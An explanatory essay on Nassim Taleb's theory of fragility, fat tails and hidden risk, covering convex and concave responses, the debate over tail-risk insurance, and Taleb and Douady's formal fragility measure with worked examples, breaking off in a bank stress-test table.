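# Taleb's theory of fragility and hidden risk, and its use in judging technological interventions in nature

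## Taleb's question and the ideas it rests on

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a Lebanese-American essayist, probability researcher and former options trader. His theory of fragility starts from the claim that in many fields a few rare events do most of the damage, and that nobody can forecast them with useful accuracy. He therefore advises people to ask how the thing at risk, such as a bank or a food supply, would respond to a shock much larger than usual. With several co-authors, he later extended this advice into a rule for forbidding some technologies, above all genetically modified crops. The same reasoning applies to pandemics, climate policy and two proposals for deliberately altering nature: solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through wild populations.

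Taleb traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, from December 1984 to January 2005, according to NYU Tandon's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb*. He closed 650,000 option transactions before he turned to scholarship, by the count in his own *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb*. In 1999 he founded Empirica Capital, which sold investors protection against market crashes, and ran it until 2005. He was a professor of risk engineering at New York University from 2008 until he retired in 2022, and now has a post at the American University in Beirut. His trading years gave him long practice with extreme events and a commercial interest in the view that other people underestimate them.

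Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) is about how often people mistake luck for skill. *The Black Swan* (2007) takes its title from the belief that all swans are white, which a single black swan disproves. Taleb calls an event a black swan if it is rare, has large consequences, and past experience gave no reason to expect it. He had already written in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (2004) that people invent explanations for such events afterwards, which makes them look more predictable than they were. Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 2001, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the attackers.

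The Los Angeles Times' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb’s ‘Antifragile’ dares us to expect the unexpected* (2012) pointed out that neither book offered a remedy. Taleb addressed this gap in *Antifragile* (2012), where he described things that gain from disorder and how to build more of them. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he argues that people who make risky decisions should bear part of the harm when those decisions fail, partly for fairness and partly because failure then removes dangerous decision-makers from the system.

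### From forecasting to exposure

In *Learning to Love Volatility* (2012), Taleb wrote that the aim of *The Black Swan* was to create institutions that survive black swans or even gain from them, not to call for better forecasting, as some readers had thought. He had set out the reasoning during the financial crisis in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), where he argued that a person's exposure often matters more than the accuracy of their beliefs. For example, an investor who borrowed heavily to buy a share can go bankrupt after being only slightly wrong about it, while an investor without debts can be badly wrong about the same share and carry on.

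Taleb's stock example is a coffee cup on a table. Nobody knows when an earthquake will next shake the table, but anyone can see that it will either leave the cup as it is or break it, not improve it. That judgement needs no forecast or record of past earthquakes. Taleb summarises the idea as "Fragility can be measured; risk is not measurable" in a passage of *Antifragile* reproduced in Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications*.

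The second half of the slogan goes too far even by Taleb's own account, since he grants in *The Fourth Quadrant* that statistical methods work well wherever no single event can dominate the total. The first half depends on having seen how similar things respond to shocks. People know how cups respond to a fall because they have broken many. They have no such experience with something unique, like the food web of a particular sea, so its response to a large shock is itself partly unknown.

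The cup is *fragile* because variation and uncertainty harm it. Taleb thinks the opposite of fragile is *antifragile*, a word he coined in his essay *Antifragility* (2011), and that most people are mistaken in naming "robust" or "solid" instead. The essay illustrates the difference with parcels. A sender marks a fragile parcel "handle with care". A *robust* parcel needs no label, because rough treatment does it little harm or good. An antifragile parcel would be marked "please mishandle", because its contents would benefit from the knocks. A muscle is antifragile because it grows under heavy loads, up to the load that tears it.

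That limit belongs to the definition. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, an application of the theory to cancer treatment, specify that an antifragile thing must gain from variation and also have protection against extreme losses, because it has to survive in order to gain. They add that the property holds only for one source of variation at a time and over a certain range. (The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses "fragility" for something else, namely how easily a catastrophe could occur.)

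### Thin tails and fat tails

A probability distribution gives the possible values of an uncertain quantity and how likely each one is. Its graph often has a hump in the middle, where the common values lie, and slopes down on either side into *tails*, which hold the rare extremes.

Suppose the heaviest person alive joins a thousand people picked at random. If that person weighs three times the average, they make up about 0.3 percent of the group's total weight, as Taleb calculated in his Stanford talk *How Things Gain from Disorder* (2013). In a crowd of ten thousand, the share drops to 0.03 percent. If Bill Gates joins the thousand instead, he holds about 99.9 percent of the group's total wealth, according to the version of the example from *The Black Swan* given in Western Oregon University's *Taleb's Concepts of Mediocristan and Extremistan*. Wealth is *fat-tailed*, meaning that a single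 case can dominate the sum, while body weight is *thin-tailed*, meaning that none can. Taleb calls the thin-tailed domain Mediocristan and the fat-tailed one Extremistan.

This difference changes how disasters happen. Taleb (2020) illustrates it in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* with two pairs of strangers. If the first pair's heights add up to 4.1 metres, both people are most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If the second pair has $36 million between them, one person most likely has nearly all of it.

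The bell curve, the standard thin-tailed distribution, shows why. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations, a gauge of the typical spread. The chance of exceeding the average by more than three standard deviations is 0.00135, so the chance of doing so twice in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of exceeding it by more than six is about one in a billion. Two large deviations are therefore about 1,800 times more likely than one twice as large. When tails are thin, ruin requires a run of bad luck, and an insurer can spread the risk over many customers. When tails are fat, ruin is more likely to come from one enormous loss, and Taleb warns insurers never to write an uncapped contract against that kind of catastrophe.

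In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme events are still rare, but they are far larger than under a bell curve. More of the observations also land close to the average. When Taleb fattens the tails of a bell curve, the share within one standard deviation rises from 68 percent to between 75 and 95 percent, so most days look calmer than they would under a bell curve.

### Concave and convex responses

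Tails describe the shocks, but the damage also depends on the shape of the thing's response to them. A fall from ten metres will probably kill a person, while ten separate falls from one metre will not, so each extra metre must do more harm than the one before it. Taleb calls such a response *concave*, meaning that a rise in stress does more harm than an equal fall would do good. A *convex* response is the reverse, with more to gain than to lose from equal changes in either direction. These names refer to a graph of how well the thing fares, and a graph of the damage would curve the other way.

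A concave response makes variation harmful even when the average stays put. Taleb's illustration is a grandmother who can spend two hours at 70°F, or one hour at 0°F followed by one at 140°F. The average temperature is the same, and only the first plan is safe. In symbols, if f(x) is her health at temperature x, then

f(½x₁ + ½x₂) > ½f(x₁) + ½f(x₂).

Mathematicians call this relation, and the reverse one for convex functions, Jensen's inequality. A die shows the convex case. The average roll is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25. Squaring each roll first and then averaging gives about 15.17. The extra 2.92 comes entirely from the spread of the rolls. Anyone who plans only for the average will therefore undervalue convex things and overrate the safety of concave ones.

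Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, use an argument from survival to explain why fragile things respond in this accelerating way. The Earth has about three million tiny earthquakes a year. If the damage to a house were proportional to the strength of each tremor, the small ones would have brought it down long ago. Since the house still stands, small shocks must do disproportionately little harm compared with large ones. The argument is good for objects with a long history of small shocks, but it is weaker for new objects and doesn't account for slow wear, as when repeated light loads crack a metal part. Taleb and Douady then build a formal measure of fragility from the curvature of the response.

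### Options

Taleb took the vocabulary from his former work as a trader. Taleb and West recall that many things visibly benefit from volatility, the trader's word for the size of swings, but that only quantitative finance had names for this property. The standard instrument in that field is the *option*, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a fixed date.

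An option might let its holder buy a share, now priced at $100, for $100 a year from now. If the share is equally likely to end the year at $90 or $110, the option pays either nothing or $10, an average of $5. If the two possible prices are $70 and $130 instead, the average payoff rises to $15, although the average share price is still $100. The holder has a convex position and can lose only the fee paid for the option but gain a great deal. The seller has a concave position and can earn at most the fee, with no fixed limit on the loss.

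When Taleb was new on the trading floor, a colleague pointed out a man named Ed who had made seven million in seven years and lost it in seven seconds. Taleb thinks much of banking works this way, with small steady profits and a rare loss that exceeds them all. The coffee cup is even worse off, because it can break but gains nothing in the meantime.

An option also lets someone profit without knowing the future. Aristotle told a story about the philosopher Thales of Miletus, who put down small deposits for the use of olive presses and made a fortune when the harvest was rich. Aristotle credited this success to a forecast from the stars. Taleb replies that Thales did not need a forecast, because a bad harvest would have cost him only the deposits, and he could have repeated the bet many times. This reading assumes that the deposits cost less than the right to use the presses was worth. Otherwise,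 Thales would have made no profit on average, however often he repeated the bet.

### Complex systems and precaution

The fragility of a natural system is harder to judge than that of a cup, which faces a few obvious dangers, or an option, whose payoff is set out in writing. The first reason is that the system's parts depend on one another in ways that are difficult to see. Sea otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp. Where fur hunters removed the otters, urchins multiplied and stripped whole kelp forests. Fish that sheltered there lost their habitat, an effect that a study of otters alone would not have shown.

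Feedback, in which an effect influences its own cause, can enlarge a change or damp it. Melting sea ice uncovers dark water, the water absorbs more heat, and the heat melts more ice. Many systems also have thresholds. In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (2012), Taleb gives the example of a drive to the airport. Extra cars make almost no difference until the road is nearly full, and then, by his rough figures, 10% more cars can make the journey 50% longer. Similarly, a shallow lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby fields for years before algae take over. A small trial that stays below the threshold doesn't show what would happen above it.

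Some harms can also spread through a whole system. These are *systemic* risks, as opposed to local ones such as a landslide, which stops at the foot of the slope. The blight that destroyed Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s reproduced and travelled, and field after field was planted with the same few varieties. Taleb uses the resulting famine as an example of overspecialisation. In the passages that Farnam Street reproduces, he links runaway chains of events mainly to man-made systems and describes natural systems as thriving on shocks. That division looks too neat, because epidemics and invading species also spread through wild populations.

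Governments had a rule for acting under this kind of ignorance before Taleb wrote about it. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, they adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, whose Principle 15 is the best-known version of the *precautionary principle*. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to delay cost-effective steps against environmental damage (text from GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*). The Biosafety Clearing-House notes that the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in living modified organisms, also invokes the principle in its statement of purpose.

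The Rio wording is modest. It removes one excuse for delay, but it keeps cost in the calculation, bans nothing, and doesn't specify who has to prove what. Taleb had already taken a stricter position in *The Fourth Quadrant*. He argued that where rare events can do great harm, people need evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger. He wrote that nobody waits for proof that water is poisonous before declining to drink it. In 2014 he and four co-authors based their own precautionary rule on this asymmetry.

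The water example works because another glass is usually available. A farmer whose crop is failing, or a health ministry facing a new virus, may have no safe alternative, and refusing to act can also end in disaster. People also can't wait for full understanding, since they farmed and practised medicine for thousands of years with very little of it. So the practical question is when people may alter a system they do not fully understand, and how much they must first know about the worst that could follow.

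## How rare large losses stay out of sight

Suppose a bet pays its holder $1 in most years and costs $200 in a bad year, and each year has a 1 in 100 chance of being bad. The average result per year is

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $200 = −$1.01,

so nobody should want it. Yet the chance of 30 good years in a row is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. Roughly three holders in four will go 30 years without a loss, and their records will show a steady gain of $1 a year. The others will do much worse than the true average, since a single bad year in 30 brings the yearly result down to −$5.70. No 30-year record comes out anywhere near −$1.01. Someone who wanted a 95 percent chance of seeing even one bad year would have to watch the bet for 299 years.

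A clean record is only weak evidence that a fund is safe. Suppose an investor thinks a fund is equally likely to hold this bet or a harmless one that earns $1 every year. Thirty years without a loss are certain with the harmless bet and 74 percent likely with the risky one, so after seeing such a record, the investor should raise the probability that the bet is harmless from 50 to only 57 percent.

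An investor who looks at many funds can still miss the risk, because the worst cases drop out of the sample. If a thousand funds each made such a bet, about 260 would have a bad year within 30 years, and many of those would close. The survivors would show mostly unbroken gains. Taleb argues in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008) that data on anything exposed to rare, ruinous losses have this flaw, which makes the average return look too high and the risk too low.

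### Averages under fat tails

Every bad year in the $200 bet brings the same loss, but real losses vary in size. A common model of fat-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is (L/x)ᵃ. L is the smallest possible loss, and a, the *tail exponent*, sets how quickly large losses become rare, so a lower exponent means a fatter tail. At an exponent of about 1.16, the largest fifth of the losses makes up four-fifths of the total, the same "80/20" pattern often quoted for land ownership in Italy.

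When a is above 1, the true mean is aL/(a − 1). Putting that value in place of x gives the share of draws above the mean, and the rest fall below it:

share below the mean = 1 − ((a − 1)/a)ᵃ.

If the cost of large fires followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.16 and a minimum of $1 million, the mean cost would be $7.25 million. About 90 percent of fires would cost less than the mean, and half would cost less than $1.82 million. The costliest 1 percent would account for 53 percent of total losses.

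Most short records understate the average loss because they miss the few enormous losses. The occasional record that includes one greatly overstates it. These errors cancel over all possible records, but an insurer has only one. More data improves the estimate very slowly. Taleb calculates that a distribution with 80/20 tails needs about 100 billion observations to estimate its mean as accurately as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

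When the rare events are gains rather than losses, a short record makes results look worse than they really are. Taleb contrasts a bank, whose surprises are nearly all losses, with a biotechnology company, whose surprises are usually good.

His remedy is to stop averaging the data directly. If K is the largest value seen so far and f(x) is the probability density, which gives the relative likelihood of each value, the mean splits into a visible part and a hidden one:

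E(X) = ∫ x f(x) dx from L to K + ∫ x f(x) dx from K to ∞.

Taleb estimates the tail exponent from the data and then calculates the whole mean from the formula. In research with Pasquale Cirillo on deaths in war, this "shadow mean" was 3.3 to 3.8 times the plain average. The method assumes that the same curve continues beyond the worst case on record, which the data cannot confirm. The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. With L set to 1, the mean is 7.25 at an exponent of 1.16 and 21 at 1.05. Taleb had made much the same objection in *The Fourth Quadrant*, where a smaller-than-usual error in the exponent multiplied the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. So a shadow mean is good evidence that a plain average may be far too low, but much weaker evidence of the right figure.

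Planners make a cruder version of the mistake when they build a levee only as high as the worst flood on record. That flood exceeded the previous record, so a levee built to the previous record would have failed.

### The turkey and the fourth quadrant

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that people feed for a thousand days. Each meal strengthens the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, so the turkey is most confident just before it is slaughtered. Taleb also tells of a friend who bought subprime mortgage loans with borrowed money on the grounds that 30 years of history showed the trade was safe. The $200 bet would also look safe over 30 years three times out of four.

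The turkey mistakes absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Not seeing something is strong evidence that it isn't there only if it would have been hard to miss, like an elephant in a small room. Thirty years without a large loss are poor evidence that a bet is safe, because a bad bet would probably have produced the same record. Fat tails make that record even weaker evidence, because the events that matter most are the ones least likely to have happened yet.

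A single huge deviation can rule out thin tails, which no run of quiet days can establish. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners described the cause as a "10 sigma" event, meaning a move of ten standard deviations. The chance of such a move is about 1 in 10²³ under a bell curve, but 1 in 203 under the fat-tailed alternative that Taleb uses for comparison. If those are the only two candidates, even someone who began 99.9 percent sure of the bell curve should abandon it after such an event.

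Taleb uses this to classify where statistics can be trusted. He sorts cases by whether the distribution has thin or fat tails, and by whether the decision depends only on an event happening or also on its size.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Only whether it happens matters** | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: well-studied problems, but few real decisions |
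| **Size matters too** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: do not rely on statistical estimates |

Taleb holds that the size of an event matters in decisions about epidemics, climate and natural catastrophes, but not in those about ordinary medical treatment. His data come from 43 economic series. For silver, a single day in 46 years accounted for 94 percent of the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are. Under a bell curve, the largest day would have accounted for less than 1 percent. Ordinary variation carried over from one year to the next, but large losses in one year did not predict large losses in the next, so a bank that tests itself against the last crisis may learn little about the next one.

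Taleb's advice for decisions in the fourth quadrant includes holding spare capital or capping the possible loss. A cap moves the decision into the third quadrant, but it costs money, and it is hard to decide how much to pay without some idea of how likely the loss is.

Anyone using Taleb's four-quadrant map must also judge whether the tails are fat, often from the same inadequate record. As a precaution, Taleb advises treating unknown cases as fat-tailed, so putting a case in the fourth quadrant doesn't show that a large loss is likely.

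### Do people pay too little for protection?

If the holder of the $200 bet bought fairly priced insurance, he or she would soon see that the bet was bad. A policy that covered any loss beyond $50 would pay out $150 once a century on average, so a fair premium would be $1.50 a year, and the holder would lose 50 cents even in good years. If the insurer also overlooked the rare loss and charged only 30 cents, the bet would become profitable for the holder, at the insurer's expense.

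Taleb has argued that investors like steady gains with a rare large loss, so they sell protection against such losses too cheaply, and a patient buyer should profit.

In *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, Ilmanen (2012) reached the opposite conclusion. He surveyed the returns on insurance-like assets, which pay off in a catastrophe, and lottery-like assets, which offer a small chance of a very large gain. Sellers of both earned positive long-run returns in a wide range of markets, while buyers did poorly. He tested the explanation that investors like both kinds of payoff enough to overpay for them.

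In a published comment (2013), Taleb accused Ilmanen of leaving out the events that mattered most, starting with the stock market crash of 1987. An option that pays only after an extreme move costs very little, and in a crash it pays a huge multiple of its price. Taleb calculated that an option 12 standard deviations from the current price would return 5,000 times its daily cost if such a move occurred, or about 20 years of a seller's income. At 20 standard deviations the multiple was 230,000, and he wanted more than 2,000 years of data without a crash on that scale before anyone called selling such an option safe. He also objected that Ilmanen had ignored bank loans, which likewise bring small, steady income and a rare large loss. Taleb put the losses of 2008 at more than $5 trillion, enough by his reckoning to cancel every gain that anyone had ever made from selling this kind of risk.

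Another of his objections concerns the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. Suppose someone buys volatility at 10 percent for two periods, and actual volatility is 4 percent in one and 15 percent in the other. The buyer gains even though the average, 9.5 percent, is below the purchase price, because the contract pays roughly according to the square of volatility. The squares of 4 and 15 average 120.5, while the square of 10 is 100.

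Option sellers can also fail before the final payoff is known. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer went bankrupt when implied volatility jumped and the options he had sold soared in price, although those options expired worthless a few weeks later.

Taleb conceded that options close to the current market price are too expensive, and said he used to sell them himself. The remaining dispute was about the far tail. In his response, printed with the comment, Ilmanen denied having recommended selling insurance. He had found that sellers earn more over time but suffer sharp losses in bad times. He thought Taleb had overlooked the main attraction of protection, which is that it pays when investors most need the money. A buyer may sensibly accept an average loss in return, as homeowners do with fire insurance.

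Taleb argues that a few decades of prices cannot show that far-tail protection is too expensive. The argument is strong, but it also weakens his own position, because the same prices could not show that it is too cheap either.

Later data do cover the crash of 1987. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) studied options on the US stock market from August 1987 to December 2022, including *puts*, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and so gain value when the market falls. Puts tend to lose money in a rising market even if their price is fair, so Dew-Becker and Giglio subtracted the return that each option's exposure to the market would predict. The remainder was strongly negative until about 2010 and has since been indistinguishable from zero. They also simulated options back to 1926 using daily trades in the market itself. These synthetic options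 showed no significant loss in any period, which suggests that ordinary shareholders were never willing to pay much extra for crash protection. Dew-Becker and Giglio think the earlier overpricing arose because dealers charged extra for a risk they could not easily pass on.

Buyers of protection overpaid for two decades and have since paid about the right price, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people sell protection too cheaply. However, the options in the study had fixed prices within 10 percent of the market level, much less extreme than those Taleb has in mind.

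Universa Investments, a fund that Taleb advises, specialises in that kind of protection. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 34 percent between February 19 and March 23, 2020, and Universa reported a return of 3,612 percent. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *An AQR Warning and a 3,612% Return*, the investment firm AQR warned that headlines about such returns left out the long-term cost, and that the funds that gain most in a crash probably lose, in good times, most or all of the money committed to them. Universa, which like AQR had a commercial interest in the dispute, answered that its combination of shares and protection had beaten the S&P 500 since March 2008. According to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return*, AQR had tested baskets of puts, not that kind of combined portfolio. Advisor Perspectives' commentary *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020)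 sided with Taleb but conceded that outsiders do not know exactly what Universa buys.

A return of 3,612 percent is about $36 of profit on each dollar. If the buyer loses the whole dollar in every quiet year, one such crash pays for 36 quiet years. The strategy then makes money on its own only if crashes of that size come more often than about once in 37 years, and a record that starts in 2008 is too short to show whether they do. The strategy is the reverse of the $200 bet, with small regular losses and a rare large gain.

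Protection that loses money by itself may still improve a portfolio, because it supplies cash when shares are cheap. In *Long Volatility Premium* (2026), Dubach describes how the investment firm One River tested this by adding shares to offset the put options' built-in bet against the market. Dubach finds the case for protection reasonable but notes that simulations on past prices do not prove it.

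Surveys also cast doubt on the idea that investors forget about crashes. William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Robert Shiller found in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (2016) that over 26 years, US investors put the chance of a severe one-day crash well above its historical rate, especially after recent falls. Taleb reprints their abstract as an example of a fallacy, since the historical rate may understate the true risk. His criticism of the benchmark is fair, but these investors were plainly not ignoring the danger. Option prices are also sensitive to recent events. They implied roughly bell-curve odds of a large fall before the 1987 crash and much higher odds afterwards. Perhaps people neglect rare losses mainly during long calm periods and overpay for protection after a scare.

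### When a hidden loss is only a possibility

After a thousand days of meals, a family dog has the same record as the turkey, but nothing happens to it on day 1,001. People feed the two animals for different reasons. To learn why it is being fed, a turkey would need evidence other than its own meals, such as the fate of last year's turkeys.

If the yearly chance of a bad year in the $200 bet were 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 100, the bet would earn about 50 cents a year on average and be worth taking. It would show a clean 30-year record 93 percent of the time, against 74 percent for the 1-in-100 version, so someone who saw only a clean record could hardly tell which version it came from. A large loss could lie behind any clean record, including those of the alternatives, so the mere possibility of one doesn't count against any particular choice.

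Evidence about how a large loss would happen can help reveal the risk. Someone who sells an uncapped option can see from the contract that the loss has no limit. In 2006, Taleb warned that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, judging by its risks, seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite". The company's own staff considered the dangerous events unlikely, but the government had to take it over two years later.

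## How fragility is defined and detected

Taleb defines fragility by how fast harm grows with the size of a shock. He illustrates this with an old rabbinical story in which a king swears in anger to crush his son with a large stone. The king regrets the oath but cannot break it, so an adviser suggests cutting the stone into pebbles and pelting the boy with those. The pebbles weigh as much in total as the stone but do far less harm.

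Taleb and Douady write the comparison between one large shock and many small ones as

Π(nz) < n Π(z), for n > 1 and any nz below the breaking point.

Here Π(z) is the effect, written as a negative number, of a shock of size z, and n is the number of small shocks that add up to the large one. If a pebble does 1 unit of harm and a stone as heavy as a thousand pebbles does 50,000, then −50,000 is less than 1,000 × −1, and the son is fragile. Taleb and Douady conclude that the response must be concave, which means that harm grows faster than the size of the shock.

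That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose stresses of 1, 2 and 3 do 1, 10 and 16 units of damage. One stress of 3 is much worse than three stresses of 1, as with the stone. But going from 1 to 2 adds 9 units and going from 2 to 3 adds only 6, so the harm is no longer accelerating. Someone who looked for acceleration around a stress of 2 would miss the fragility.

### What survival proves

Taleb and Douady argue that anything that has survived must respond in this accelerating way, like the house that still stands after countless small tremors. They make the same argument about the human body. If harm were proportional to height, a one-millimetre jolt would do a ten-thousandth of the damage of a fatal ten-metre fall, and ten thousand jolts would kill. Taleb reckons that a person would then die within hours from walking around and touching things. In financial markets, moves of 0.1 percent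 are at least ten thousand times as common as moves of 10 percent. If harm were proportional to the size of the move, the small moves would do at least a hundred times as much total damage as the large ones.

This argument treats damage as permanent, but bodies heal. Suppose harm is exactly proportional to the size of the shock, and a day's shocks add up to half the damage needed to kill a person. Without healing, the person dies on the second day, but if the body repairs that damage every night, the person can live for decades. Survival therefore shows that small shocks do disproportionately little harm or that something repairs the damage between them.

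Taleb and Douady mention repair in a remark on robustness, where they exclude small, frequent variations because people notice and remedy them early. Taleb and West also give an example from breast cancer treatment, in which intermittent doses reached drug concentrations far above the toxic limit for continuous dosing, and the breaks between doses eased the toxicity.

A measured response can include repair if the measurement covers enough time. Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, defines a response over a set period. Over a full day, the person in the example shows no lasting harm up to half a fatal dose and increasing harm beyond it, which is a concave response. Over one second there is no time for repair, and the response is a straight line. The difference matters because a rapid series of small shocks can destroy something that survives by repairing itself.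 A coral reef that recovers from heatwaves fifteen years apart may not survive them five years apart, even if no heatwave is worse than before.

Taleb also grants in the 2018 paper that some medical responses may be linear at first, although he finds few examples. Acceleration is therefore a reasonable first guess for an old object that cannot repair itself, such as a cup, but it needs checking in living things.

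### The formal definition

Taleb and Douady begin with a quantity X that describes how a thing fares, such as a bank's yearly result, with lower values being worse. Its probability density is f(x) and its central value is Ω. The *left semi-deviation* is the average distance by which X falls below Ω, counting zero whenever it does not:

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, from −∞ to Ω.

This measures ordinary downward variation. Next they choose a breaking point K, somewhere below Ω, and calculate how much of that average comes from results worse than K:

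ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, from −∞ to K.

They call this the shortfall below K. Fragility is the rate at which the shortfall grows as the semi-deviation grows:

V = ∂ξ/∂s⁻.

So a thing is fragile if a little more ordinary variation brings a lot more loss beyond the breaking point.

Suppose X follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the thing breaks at −3. The shortfall is about 0.0044. If the standard deviation is 10 percent larger, the shortfall rises to 0.0106, or 2.4 times as much. A small error in estimating everyday variation therefore produces a large error in estimating the tail. If the thing breaks at −1 instead, the same change raises the shortfall by only 20 percent, but from a much higher starting point, so V is larger (1.21 against 0.11). Taleb and Douady stress that fragility depends on K, so one thing can be more fragile than another at one breaking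 point and less fragile at a different one.

The shortfall in this definition accounts for how often the thing breaks. Financiers usually calculate the average loss among the bad cases only, which Taleb and Douady consider a poor guide to fragility. In the example, when the standard deviation rises by 10 percent, the average loss beyond −3 rises only from 3.28 to 3.33. The chance of passing −3 more than doubles, but the average doesn't include that change.

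Nobody knows the probability distribution of a coffee cup's condition. Taleb and Douady therefore separate the shocks, X, from the thing's response to them, φ(X). Their *fragility transfer theorem* concerns responses that get steadily worse as the shocks do. It states that the thing is more fragile than the shocks themselves exactly when

∫ w(x) φ″(x) dx < 0, from −∞ to Ω.

Here φ″(x) is the curvature of the response, which is negative where the response is concave, and w(x) is a weight that depends on the shocks and the breaking point. For a distribution with one hump and a distant breaking point, the weight is positive in the bad tail and negative near the centre. A response that bends downward in the bad tail therefore adds fragility. Bending downward near the centre reduces the measure, because it adds proportionally more to ordinary losses than to extreme ones. Taleb and Douady prove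 in a second theorem that concavity in the tail is enough to add fragility if the response is straight elsewhere and the breaking point is far enough out, which for a bell curve is about 1.6 standard deviations below the centre.

A straight-line response has no curvature, so it neither adds to nor reduces the fragility that comes from the shocks. The theorem identifies only what the response adds, and the shocks may be dangerous enough on their own. Someone who loses $1,000 for every 1 percent fall in the market has a straight-line exposure and can still go bankrupt in a crash. Taleb later wrote in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that everything fragile must have a concave exposure. He could defend this by saying that bankruptcy is an extra harm that makes the exposure concave, but a calculation in dollars would not show that harm.

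### A test with three calculations

Since curvature reveals added fragility, Taleb and Douady propose a quick test for it:

1. Find an input that strongly affects the outcome. If the existing risk assessment treats that input as fixed, declare the risk grossly mismeasured and stop.
2. Otherwise, calculate the outcome at the expected value of the input, then at a value somewhat higher and at one equally far below.
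3. Average the two outer results and divide by the central one.

If the outcome is a loss, a ratio well above 1 indicates fragility, while a ratio of 1 means the exposure is robust over the range tested.

In their worked example, an imaginary government expects unemployment to average 9 percent over three years and forecasts a budget deficit of 200 billion. Unemployment has typically varied by one percentage point.

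| Unemployment | Budget balance |
|---|---|
| 8% | −75 billion |
| 9% | −200 billion |
| 10% | −550 billion |

A one-point fall in unemployment saves 125 billion, while a one-point rise costs 350 billion. The deficits in these two cases average 312.5 billion, so the forecast of 200 billion is 112.5 billion too low, and the ratio is 312.5/200, or 1.56. The size of the error depends on how likely each unemployment rate is, but its direction stays the same as long as the curve keeps bending the same way.

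The ratio doesn't work when the central result is zero. If the government had another 200 billion of income in every case, the three balances would be +125, 0 and −350 billion. The curve would be just as bent, but the ratio would require dividing by zero. Subtracting the central result from the average avoids this problem and gives −112.5 billion with or without the extra income.

The same check works on probabilities. The technical appendix to *Antifragile*, *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, considers an event three standard deviations from the average, which has a chance of about 1 in 740 under a bell curve. If the true standard deviation is 5 percent higher than the estimate, the chance rises by 60 percent, and if it is 5 percent lower, the chance falls by 40 percent. These changes average to a 10 percent rise, though Taleb says the 1 in 740 estimate is about 20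 percent too low. The error grows quickly for rarer events.

To test an airport, Taleb and Douady would compare the usual travel time with the average of the times when traffic is 10 percent higher and 10 percent lower. If a 40-minute journey took 60 minutes with more traffic and 38 minutes with less, the average would be 49 minutes, about 1.2 times the usual time. They would then call the system over-optimised, meaning that it has too little spare capacity. Taleb saw the effect on a Saturday evening in November 2011, when New York officials let a film company block part of the 59th Street Bridge. By his account, the officials expected delays of a few minutes at worst, and he spent two hours moving a few blocks.

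Taleb and Douady suggest that a bank which has tested itself against a 15 percent fall in the stock market should repeat the calculation at 10 and 20 percent. If its loss increases much more between 15 and 20 percent than between 10 and 15, its risk is growing in the tail.

Large banks have an obvious reason to respond in this way, since a seller who cannot wait pushes down the price of whatever is left to sell. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's hidden bets and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures within three days. Taleb puts the loss from the forced sale at close to $6 billion and thinks a sale a tenth as large would have cost nothing, because the market could have absorbed it. That comparison is a guess, since nobody made the smaller sale, but the mechanism is plausible.

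### Twelve banks and seven countries

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, tried the test on simulated bank failures and public debt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the study as a working paper, with a note that it did not represent the IMF's views. It uses the difference instead of the ratio:

gap = ½ [f(a + Δ) + f(a − Δ)] − f(a),

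where a is the central value of the input, Δ is the change and f is the outcome.

The study tested 12 large US banks against a hypothetical slump with almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. The outcome was each bank's Tier 1 capital ratio, which is its own loss-absorbing funds divided by its risk-weighted assets. Taleb and colleagues then recalculated the ratio with total growth over the period 3 percentage points lower and 3 points higher. The table gives their results for four of the banks, in percentage points of capital, with rank 1 for the worst bank.

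| Bank | Change in the slump | Further change, worse growth | Change, better growth | Gap | Rank by slump | Rank by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −18.62 | −4.25 | +3.67 | −0.293 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | −15.07 | −0.48 | +0.43 | −0.025 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | −8.48 | −4.01 | +2.28 | −0.863 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | +2.27 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0.001 | 12 | 11 |

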